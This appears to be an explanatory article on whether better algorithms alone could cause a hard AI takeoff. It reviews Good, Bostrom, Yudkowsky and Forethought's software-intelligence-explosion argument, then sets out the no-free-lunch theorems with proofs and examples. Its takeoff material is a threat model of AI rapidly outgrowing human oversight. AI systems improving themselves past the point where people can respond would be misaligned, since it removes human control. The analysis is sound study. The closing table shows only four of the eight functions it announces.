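# Hard takeoff from better algorithms, and what the no-free-lunch theorems say about it

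## What a hard takeoff from better algorithms would be

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days to about a year, too fast for society to respond. In a hard takeoff from better algorithms, AI systems would find better ways of building AI, and the resulting systems would find still better ways, using only the chips already in data centres.

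Some researchers think that once AI systems can do AI research, they could make each other better fast enough to produce a hard takeoff through software improvements alone. Others argue that this is mathematically impossible, because the no-free-lunch theorems show that all algorithms have the same average performance across every possible problem. A third group does not rely on the theorems but still expects progress to slow, because improvements will get harder to find and the work will have to wait for things that software can't speed up.

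### Good's argument and the step it skips

The idea goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people could. Good wrote that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century.

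Good's date was wrong, but his argument is still in use. Its weak point is the claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good tacitly relies on repetition, in which one AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is more able than the last. But repetition alone is not enough to produce an explosion, as a toy example shows.

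Suppose we could score machines on a single scale, and the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100. It designs a successor that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, and each later gain is also half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but none ever reaches 120. If instead every gain is 10 points and every round takes a year, the machines improve indefinitely, but at a steady 10 points a year. An explosion requires the gains to grow from round to round or the rounds to get shorter, and Good gave no reason to expect either.

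The philosopher Nick Bostrom later put the missing piece into a formula, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A commentary on the book, *Superintelligence 6*, gives it as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of change is the first divided by the second. In Good's reasoning, smarter machines increase optimization power by doing more and better design work. If recalcitrance grows just as fast, because the easy improvements are made first, the rate of change does not rise.

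In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers made the hidden premise explicit. He named it the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. (This wording is from *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of how writers since Good have used these terms.) Nine economists have since built the question into formal models. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's sentence and reply that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if some input that the machines cannot supply holds up the loop. Good may still be right, but that depends on how much a given gain in ability adds to the next gain, which is a fact about the world that the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't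 settle.

### Three terms that people confuse

"Takeoff" usually means the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, and its speed is how long that takes. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, calls this the classic definition but adds that both endpoints are hard to pin down. Definitions also differ on what counts as fast. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, defines a hard takeoff (also "FOOM") as one that takes minutes, days or months, and a soft takeoff as one that takes years or decades. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries, so a six-month takeoff would be hard under LessWrong's definition but moderate under his.

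These boundaries matter because they indicate how much time there is to respond. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Bostrom expected a slow takeoff to let governments react to new developments, and to let people test somewhat more powerful systems before building much more powerful ones. The limit is set at about a year because few governments could notice a problem of this kind, agree on a law and enforce it in less time.

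Some writers instead measure takeoff speed by economic growth. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Economic measures like this can be checked, but they may register a takeoff late. Planned Obsolescence describes the fast view as one in which AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months while physical technology hardly changes, and the machines and materials come only afterwards.

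Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build better ones, whether or not humans still take part. This definition is deliberately wide because writers apply the term to anything from slight AI help to full automation. A note from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, distinguishes three uses. Some people count any feedback from AI models to the improvement of AI models. Others require feedback so strong that growth outpaces an exponential, which means that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. The strictest use requires the AI to do all the work alone. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, uses the term in this strict sense, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. The company said this had not happened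 yet and was not inevitable.

By contrast, the computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press, in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), that a kind of recursive self-improvement had been going on for years, because people already used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic and Thickstun use the term for different things but do not disagree about any fact here, and a headline announcing that recursive self-improvement has begun could mean either. How much AI systems now contribute to AI research is a separate, empirical question. Cunningham and colleagues found the term so confusing that they stopped using it for technical purposes. Ord keeps it and uses it as broadly as possible, to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

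The word "self" is also misleading because it suggests a single program that rewrites its own code, which is only one possibility. An AI system that trains an entirely new model is taking part in the same process. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says the word describes only the process's feedback structure and has no further philosophical meaning.

An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up as it goes and carries AI far beyond human ability. Definitions of this also vary in strictness. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) requires only that years of progress be compressed into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues define an explosion as a curve in a mathematical model along which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Ord, who works with such curves, doubts that anyone in the field expects capabilities to actually become infinite.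 People in the field usually believe that a runaway curve could describe AI progress well over some stretch, possibly a very large one, before some limit applies.

So AI systems can help to improve AI without causing an explosion, as in the example of the machines that never reach 120. An explosion can also be too slow to count as a hard takeoff. If each round of improvement depends on mines, factories and power stations, progress might speed up for years before it got out of control, and people would have warning.

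### More chips and better algorithms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names computing power, algorithmic advances and data as three inputs to progress at the frontier of AI. For takeoff speed, the useful distinction is between the chips and everything that people do with them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, express this distinction with two functions. A developer who spends *i* dollars at current chip prices gets *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) computing operations. A model trained with those operations reaches performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Better chips improve *f*ₕ, so a dollar buys more operations, while better algorithms improve *f*ₐ, so the same operations yield a better model.

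Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of AI performance, so doubling it halves the computing power needed. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives as examples of gains the switch to the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and the arrival of models that reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI also counts better training data, and suspects that data account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. For this reason, much of the literature says "software" rather than "algorithms".

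Pilz and colleagues give an example in which both cheaper computing and better algorithms contributed. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least two hundredfold. Over roughly that period, computing power per dollar doubled about every two years, which explains a factor of four and leaves a factor of about fifty. Improvements in image-recognition algorithms halved the computation required every nine months, a factor of about forty over four years.

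A more efficient training algorithm can have the same effect as extra chips. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days, which takes a million chip-days, and its researchers then find a training method that is ten times as efficient. The laboratory can now train the same model in 100,000 chip-days, using 1,000 chips for 100 days or all 10,000 for ten days. Or it can use the full million chip-days to train a better model, which would have taken ten million chip-days under the old method, or 100,000 chips running for 100 days. For training, the laboratory is in the same position as a rival with ten times as many chips and the old method. Researchers call the product of the efficiency gain and the actual training computation "effective compute".

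Similar arithmetic applies to running a finished model. If a laboratory has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers at once, and someone finds a way to run each on a tenth of the computing power, it can run 10,000. Ord writes this as *L* = *CA*, where *L* is the amount of AI labour, *C* the computing power devoted to it and *A* the efficiency. In many models of takeoff, this equation completes a feedback loop, because the AI researchers raise *A* and a higher *A* means more AI researchers. Reducing the computing power needed for training does not necessarily reduce the computing power needed to run the finished model, and the two can improve at different times.

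Treating better algorithms as equivalent to more chips is a simplification. Epoch AI notes that it assumes the same gain at every scale, whereas some innovations save far more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. If much of the progress comes from such innovations, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips gains less from a better algorithm than the example suggests.

### Why the route through algorithms could be fast

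A laboratory that wants ten times as many chips has to order them, wait for a factory to make them, and find buildings and electricity to run them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says these manufacturing and construction cycles take years. An improved AI researcher is software, so once one copy exists, every suitable machine in the company can run it, and it can start on the next improvement almost immediately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls the result a software feedback loop, in which AI capabilities keep improving without scaling up physical inputs.

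Only some algorithmic improvements take effect "almost immediately". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes more efficient ways of running models, which lower costs at once, from better training algorithms, which require a new training run. In the example above, that run took 100 days under the old method and ten under the new. The software loop is therefore much faster than one that depends on making new chips, but it is not instantaneous, and whether it ends in a hard takeoff depends heavily on how short each round can become. The paper also gives another reason to watch algorithms, which is that improving them is largely ordinary research and engineering, intellectual work that AI may take over relatively early.

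Much of the disagreement between people who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a slow one is about whether better software is enough for AI to improve AI at an accelerating rate. In the fast scenario, it is. In the slow scenario that Planned Obsolescence sketches, the acceleration gets going only once machines have also automated physical work, including chip-making, though the world still becomes unrecognisable within a matter of years.

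### Doing the same task for less, and doing a new one

Better algorithms have two effects, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that developers can reach a higher level on the same budget. Epoch AI illustrates the performance effect with two OpenAI models that took the same amount of computing power to train. The small model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does substantially better than GPT-3, released in 2020, on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions.

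Efficiency and capability are different. A developer can often turn greater efficiency into greater capability by spending the savings on a larger training run, but this doesn't always work. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a hundredfold gain in efficiency would make them cheaper to run but hardly any better. Pilz and colleagues also distinguish performance, a number such as a model's error in predicting the next word, from capabilities, the problems that the model can solve in the real world. Where there is room to improve, performance tends to improve smoothly, but capabilities may arrive abruptly and are harder to predict.

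Some advances cannot be measured as gains in efficiency. Epoch AI observes in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* that early models might need arbitrarily large amounts of computing power to match today's best. It would be misleading to call a newer algorithm "a thousand times as efficient" at a task that the old one could not have done with any realistic number of chips.

A hard takeoff requires AI to gain new capabilities, not just become much cheaper. Ten copies of a mediocre chess player can play ten games at once, but together they do not amount to a grandmaster. Ord makes this criticism of the recent economic models, in which computational efficiency explodes. They describe an efficiency explosion, or more exactly a labour explosion, in which the same chips run ever more AI workers, each about as clever as before. Ord regards this as something like a lower bound, since the workers could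 at any point start making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was more productive. But these models leave out how much intelligence such work would yield.

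## The case that better algorithms could cause a hard takeoff

The earliest detailed case for a hard takeoff concerned a single machine that makes itself smarter. In 1998 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term "seed AI" for a first system slightly better than humans at general problem-solving. Programmers would have to build only this system, which would then design better AIs. By 2017, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, Yudkowsky was asking more broadly how the power of any thinking system grows with more resources and further improvement, and he treated self-improvement as only one part of the answer.

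### Returns on reinvested thinking

An AI that uses its abilities to get better algorithms or more chips is making an investment, and it can reinvest the gains. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that the key issue is the rate of return. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if *k* is above 1.

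The speed of a chain reaction also depends on how soon the new neutrons arrive. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

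Yudkowsky described three possible futures for AI in these terms. In a "fizzle", *k* is below 1, because small gains in performance require exponentially more computing power, and the AI soon runs out of improvements it has the computing power to make. In "combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. AI joins an economy of billions of people and gradually raises the economy's growth rate, much as earlier technologies did. In an "explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, so the AI can reinvest them without waiting for new chip factories.

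The case for an explosion assumes that an AI can make major gains by doing better computer science than its inventors did, using computing power it already has or can get quickly, and that it can keep reinvesting those gains until it is far ahead of humans. Yudkowsky expects such an AI to prefer better code to better chips because it can reinvest the gains from code sooner. Similarly, an investment that grows by 0.1% every hour, with the proceeds reinvested, multiplies your money by more than 6,000 in a year, far more than one that multiplies it by 100 once a year.

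### The evidence from human evolution

None of this shows that the returns are high. Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is that natural selection seems to have kept getting good returns on improving hominid brains. By his rough figures, *Homo erectus* appeared about 3.2 million years after *Australopithecus*, and *Homo sapiens* 1.8 million years after that. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. He concedes that the choice of named fossils is arbitrary, but says that brain sizes, tools and campfires also suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress.

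He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with 19 percent, and extra thinking were of little use, selection would favour a slightly smaller brain that did the same work. Human brains instead grew to about four times the size of chimpanzees', so better brain algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. The increase was also only fourfold, which is evidence against the idea that each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

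Yudkowsky grants that competition among hominids probably came to depend more and more on intelligence, strengthening natural selection for better brains. But he argues that stronger selection could not have made up for steeply falling returns, because if the improvements had become tiny, most of them would never have spread. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a probability of only about 2*s* of spreading through a population of *N* individuals, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. With a 3 percent advantage and a population of 500,000, that is a 6 percent chance and 875 generations.

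Natural selection did not get better at designing brains throughout all this. *Homo erectus* did not use its new intelligence to edit its own genes, whereas a self-improving AI uses each gain to find the next. Yudkowsky reasons that if a designer of constant ability got steady returns, a designer that improves as it works should get accelerating ones. He therefore expects a self-improving AI either to stall without outside help or to start improving very rapidly, with little chance of an outcome in between.

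The inference is suggestive, but it doesn't give us a value for *k*. The mathematics of selection puts a lower bound on reproductive advantage, not on intelligence, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that a slightly cleverer hominid might have attracted disproportionately many mates. Natural selection also had far more trials than an AI working on a fixed stock of chips would have. By one estimate he cites, between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms lived before humans appeared. He replies that engineers need far fewer trials than blind mutation does because they can plan several steps ahead, and that they have already outdone nature at flight and at moving quickly over land.

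The gap between chimpanzees and humans is the most vivid part of the argument. Humans have visited the Moon with a brain that looks much like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain, which suggests that modest changes in design can bring huge gains in ability. But humans also far outnumber chimpanzees and can talk and write, so their knowledge accumulates over generations. That may have been a one-time gain, because a species that already accumulates knowledge can't acquire that ability again.

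Yudkowsky answers that humans may be only just past that threshold. People pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and text, while AIs could copy whole skills to each other. He acknowledges that going from no accumulation of knowledge to a little may be worth more than going from a little to a lot, but he offers the printing press as a counterexample, since it seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did. The comparison seems unlikely to settle the matter, because better brains and shared knowledge arrived together and each made the other more useful.

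### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, as support for his view. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had already beaten top professionals at the board game Go. They had learned partly from records of expert human games, and used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and no human games, and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky wrote that it had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human.

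In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied a more general version of the method, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, training a separate network for each game. Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. It then played 100 games against Stockfish without a loss, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Training was this fast partly because about 5,000 specialised chips generated the practice games, which would have taken a single chip more than two years.

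Yudkowsky used AlphaGo to argue that a simpler and better algorithm can bring a very large gain in a short time, even without a feedback loop. AlphaGo is not an example of recursive self-improvement, because no version of it designed its successor.

The obvious objection is that Go is unusually easy for a program to learn. The program has the exact rules, so it can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world, and the rules also determine who has won. Silver and colleagues add that Go's symmetrical board and simple moves suit the kind of network AlphaGo used. The method also worked for chess and shogi, which suit that kind of network less well, but those games too have exact rules and a clear result.

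AI research has this advantage only in part. A program can measure how fast a piece of code runs, or how well a trained model predicts text, but each measurement of a new training method takes a training run. No fixed set of rules determines whether a new model is a better scientist. MIRI concedes that Go is a closed system but points out that it was just as closed for humans, who took centuries to learn to play it well. Yudkowsky wants people who think rapid progress is impossible elsewhere, because information about the real world comes slowly, to state that as an assumption and watch for evidence against it. That is a fair request, but AlphaGo Zero isn't such evidence, because its feedback was exact and readily available.

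### When Bostrom's formula gives an explosion

Bostrom's formula can be used to state what an explosion requires. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) writes it as d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*, where *I* is intelligence, *O* is optimization power and *R* is recalcitrance. Benthall splits optimization power into two parts, *O* = α*I* + β, where β is the work of outside researchers and α*I* is the work of the system itself, which grows with its intelligence.

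Suppose the system does nearly all the work, and its first doubling in intelligence takes a year. What follows depends on how recalcitrance changes:

- If recalcitrance stays constant, every later doubling also takes a year, and intelligence grows exponentially.
- If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, the next doublings take two years, then four, then eight. The extra effort only just keeps up with the extra difficulty, and intelligence grows in a straight line.
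- If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, the next doublings take six months, then three, then six weeks. On paper, intelligence becomes infinite at the end of the second year.

Benthall counts exponential growth as an explosion and argues that rising recalcitrance could prevent one. Under the stricter definition, in which each doubling must take less time than the last, constant recalcitrance is the borderline. But a takeoff can be hard without meeting the stricter definition, since an AI that doubled its intelligence every week would be far beyond human ability within a year.

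Bostrom expected optimization power to rise sharply around human level. Success would attract money and researchers, and at some point the system would reach what he called "crossover", after which it would do most of the work of improving itself. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates how far ordinary tools are from crossover. If Google made its search engine 10 percent faster, and its staff spent 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05 percent of its working time, so the next improvement would arrive only very slightly sooner.

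He also thought that recalcitrance might be low. Everything except one last insight could already be in place, a new AI could become much more capable by reading the internet, or its owners could buy more chips. The commentary argues that these reasons are weak. A project would probably have used all the text and chips it could get on its way to human level, so neither would be left to provide a sudden gain. Developers of language models, for example, trained them on vast amounts of internet text long before the models could do research. One last insight could still be missing, but the commentary notes that one could say the same of any technology.

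### Chips that are waiting for the software

Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) offered a different reason to expect a sudden jump. It examined a popular argument of the time, that computing power equal to the human brain would soon be cheap and that human-level software would follow within about two decades. Critics said that faster hardware doesn't by itself produce the software. Sandberg wrote in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), that if those critics are right, human-level AI may come later but will arrive more abruptly.

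Suppose one human-level AI needs 1,000 chips, which is all a large project can afford. If the software is ready then, the project can run one copy, and after that it can expand only as fast as chips get cheaper. Now suppose the software takes another twenty years, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years. The same budget will then run about 1,000 copies on the first day, or fewer copies that think much faster. People in the field call this surplus a "hardware overhang". Salamon (2011) similarly notes that if software is the bottleneck, there may already be enough hardware to run the first human-level AI far faster than a human thinks.

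To show that software was the bottleneck, Sandberg pointed out that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. He suspected that new ideas have to come one after another, so 10,000 people working for a year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten. If he was right, a thousand copies of an AI researcher would run into the same limit as a thousand people. Faster thinking would help more than extra copies, but only until the researchers had to wait for an experiment to finish.

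The overhang in AI is smaller than it could have been, because leading developers train their models on about as many chips as they can get and so have no large stock of idle hardware that a better program could use. But there is still a surplus once training ends, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it.

### The software intelligence explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson built the modern form of the argument on this surplus in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They start from AI that can do every task in AI research and ask what would happen if the number of chips stayed fixed. Their argument requires only ordinary software improvements that feed back into research, not a sudden insight or jump in ability.

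They estimated that enough chips to train a leading model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that within a few years the number would be many millions. A company that had trained an AI able to match its best researchers could therefore put a vast research staff to work at once. That staff could speed up progress, but progress might not keep accelerating. Eth and Davidson use a toy model to illustrate the difference.

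In the model, each AI researcher writes one paper a month. Once they have written enough papers, researchers run twice as efficiently, so the same chips can run twice as many of them. The model starts with one researcher, and the first doubling takes two papers. The table compares a case in which each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last with one in which it needs one and a half times as many.

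| Doubling | Researchers at work | Papers needed, if they triple | Time taken | Papers needed, if they grow by half | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Improvements get harder to find in both cases. If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling of efficiency, progress slows, because the number of researchers only doubles. If it grows by half, each doubling takes less time than the last, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. The dividing line between these outcomes is when each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, which matches constant recalcitrance in Bostrom's formula. The returns to software research, *r*, are the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, and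 *r* = 1 at the dividing line.

The whole argument, with the status of each premise, runs as follows:

1. AI systems will become able to do all the work of AI software research. (Empirical.)
2. Soon afterwards, existing chips will be able to run enough of them to do far more research than humans do. (Empirical.)
3. This extra research labour will speed up the improvement of AI software, even with no new chips. (Empirical.)
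4. Software that runs AI researchers more efficiently lets the same chips do more research. (True by definition.)
5. This gain will outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements, so each doubling will come sooner than the last. (Empirical.)
6. Each round of improvement will be short enough for many rounds to fit into about a year. (Empirical.)
7. Those rounds will carry AI far beyond human ability before it reaches the limit of what existing chips can do. (Empirical, though theory may bear on the limit.)
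8. Nobody will stop the process or slow it down. (Empirical, and a matter of human choice.)
9. Therefore AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within about a year. (Follows from the rest.)

Premise 1 requires less than Good's ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses people at everything. An AI could satisfy it by being excellent at computer science, even if it were poor at persuading people. Yudkowsky thought the loop might start even without full automation, but he was sure it needed more than a compiler, a program that turns source code into fast machine code. A compiler can speed itself up by processing its own code, but repeating the process brings no further speedup.

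Premise 2 depends on how much computing power useful thought takes. Forethought allows that the first AI to match human experts might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what a person does in one. In that case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect the computing power needed for the same work to fall soon after, as software improves.

AI software could improve dramatically within a year even if premise 5 were false. If the first doubling took a month and each later one took 35 percent longer than the last, the software would still improve about thirtyfold in ten months. Whether that amounted to a hard takeoff would depend on premise 7, which the toy model can't help us assess because its researchers come to need less computing power but never become more able. Eth and Davidson argue that the limit is unlikely to lie just above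 human level, since humans are presumably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible. They also expect software research to produce new capabilities as well as greater efficiency. Their estimates of *r* with hardware held fixed range from below 1 to above 1, and they conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" under those conditions but that nobody can be confident either way.

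The most serious challenge to premise 3 is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. The AI researchers could also catch flawed experiments before running them, or concentrate on changes that need little computing power, such as better instructions and tools for existing models. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson goes further and sees a good chance that a shortage of computing power would not slow the process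 until its late stages. It is uncertain how much of the lost speed these methods would recover.

An objection to premise 6 is that training a leading model takes months. Forethought answers that a laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If software became thirty times as efficient, the laboratory could finish its next run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to put into a better model. Repeating this often enough would shrink training times towards zero, but the laboratory would have to find improvements fast enough to both shorten its runs and improve its models.

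## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The objections in the last section concern measurable things, such as how long it takes to train a model. The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results, so they hold regardless of any measurement. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists them alongside Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Turing's work on undecidable questions. But they apply only where their assumptions hold, and those assumptions are strong.

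One family of these theorems is about learning from examples, and the other is about searching for the best of many options. In both families, if we average over every possible problem with equal weight, the answers an algorithm already has carry no information about the answers it doesn't have, just as studying 99 tosses of a fair coin won't help you guess the hundredth.

### Learning from examples

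In supervised learning, an algorithm receives examples with their correct labels and then labels new cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. These three features give eight kinds of oatmeal, and each kind could be tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of correct labels.

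Suppose the person has tried six of the eight kinds. Whatever those six were like, four possibilities remain for the other two: both are tasty, neither is, only the first is, or only the second is. Any prediction about the two kinds is entirely right in one of these cases, half right in two and entirely wrong in one. If the four cases are equally likely, the average error is 1/2, which is what the person would get by tossing a coin. This average is the same whether the person reasons carefully from the six bowls, ignores them, or predicts the opposite of what that reasoning supports.

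The general result is due to Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. A target is a function that gives every input its correct label, and a learning algorithm is any rule that turns a set of training examples into a prediction for every input. The algorithm's error is the share of unseen inputs that it labels wrongly. If there are two possible labels, and the training examples leave out at least one input, then for every learning algorithm *A*:

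average error of *A* on unseen inputs, over all possible targets = 1/2

The reason is that, for any unseen input, exactly half of the targets that agree with the training examples give it one label and half give it the other, so any prediction is wrong for half of them. This holds for every unseen input, so the error rate averaged over these targets and all unseen inputs is also one half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that the result survives if the labels are partly random, so that two bowls of the same kind can taste different, as long as the average gives equal weight to all possible label probabilities.

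The theorem depends on counting errors only on unseen inputs. Most learning theory counts errors on all inputs, including those in the training data, and by that measure algorithms differ even in the uniform average. Someone who remembers the six bowls will make no mistakes on those and be wrong about half the time on the other two, for an average error of 1/8 over all eight kinds. Someone who forgets them all will average 1/2. Wolpert's choice seems reasonable for studying generalisation, since remembering a label isn't the same as predicting one.

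The result also depends on scoring each prediction as simply right or wrong. Wolpert (1995) noted that algorithms can differ under other measures, such as squared error. If the labels are 0 and 1, an algorithm that always guesses 0 has an average squared error of 1/2, while one that always guesses 0.5 has an error of 1/4. The second algorithm does better because it hedges, but the training examples still don't help with the unseen cases.

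Cross-validation is a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. You train each candidate on part of the data, test it on the rest, and keep the one that does best. Wolpert compared this with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the one that does worst. Both procedures are rules for getting from data to predictions, so the theorem covers both, and anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation on "as many" targets as it loses on. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert concedes that it is difficult to produce a target on which anti-cross-validation wins, and hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it. This suggests to Wolpert that scientists share an assumption about which problems they are likely to meet, although nobody has written it down precisely.

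### Searching for the best option

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search, where the aim is to find a good option by trying options one at a time. Their set-up has four parts:

- The search space *X* is a finite set of *n* candidates, such as all the possible settings of a machine.
- The set of values *Y* contains the *v* different scores that a candidate can have.
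- The objective function *f* gives each candidate its score. Each of the *n* candidates can have any of *v* scores, so there are *v*ⁿ possible objective functions.
- A search algorithm is a rule that looks at the candidates tried so far, and their scores, and picks a new candidate to try next. It never tries the same candidate twice.

The algorithm learns about *f* only by trying candidates. After *m* tries, it has produced a sequence of *m* scores, *y*. Any measure of performance has to depend on *y* alone. It could be, for instance, the best score so far or the number of tries needed to reach a particular score.

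For any two algorithms *A* and *B*, any number of tries *m* and any sequence *y*, the theorem is:

Σ *P*(*y* | *f*, *m*, *A*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *f*, *m*, *B*)

Both sums run over all *v*ⁿ objective functions, and *P*(*y* | *f*, *m*, *A*) is the probability that *A* produces the sequence *y* in *m* tries on the function *f*. If *A* uses no randomness, this probability is 0 or 1, so the sum counts the functions on which *A* produces *y*.

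Wolpert and Macready prove the theorem by induction on *m*, but it also follows from a short count. Take an algorithm with no randomness and a sequence of scores *y*₁, *y*₂, and so on up to *y*ₘ. The algorithm always tries the same first candidate, so *f* must give that candidate the score *y*₁ to produce this sequence. That score determines the next candidate, which must get the score *y*₂, and so on. The algorithm never repeats a candidate, so the sequence fixes the scores of exactly *m* candidates and leaves the other *n* − *m* free. Each of those can have any of *v* scores, so exactly *v*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions produce the sequence, whichever algorithm is used. An algorithm that makes random choices is a mixture of algorithms that don't, so the result holds for it too.

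Every possible score turns up on exactly as many functions for one algorithm as for any other, which is a stronger result than all algorithms having the same average. Hill climbing, for example, moves from the current candidate to its best neighbour. Averaged over all possible functions, it finds high scores no sooner than an algorithm that always moves to the worst neighbour, or one that picks candidates at random. Wolpert and Macready also prove a version for objective functions that change during the search, averaging over all the ways the function could change.

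### An example with eight functions

Suppose there are three candidates, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a function gives each one a score of 0 or 1. There are 2³ = 8 such functions. The aim is to find a candidate that scores 1 in as few tries as possible. Every function has at least one such candidate, except the function that is 0 everywhere.

Every result before the search ends is zero, so earlier results never change which candidate the algorithm tries next. Any algorithm without randomness therefore tries the three candidates in a fixed order. This table compares the order *a*, *b*, *c* with *c*, *b*, *a*.

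| Scores of *a*, *b*, *c* | Ever falls from *a* to *c*? | Tries in order *a*, *b*, *c* | Tries in order *c*, *b*, *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | No | No 1 to find | No 1 to find |
| 0, 0, 1 | No | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | No | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | No | 1 | 1 |
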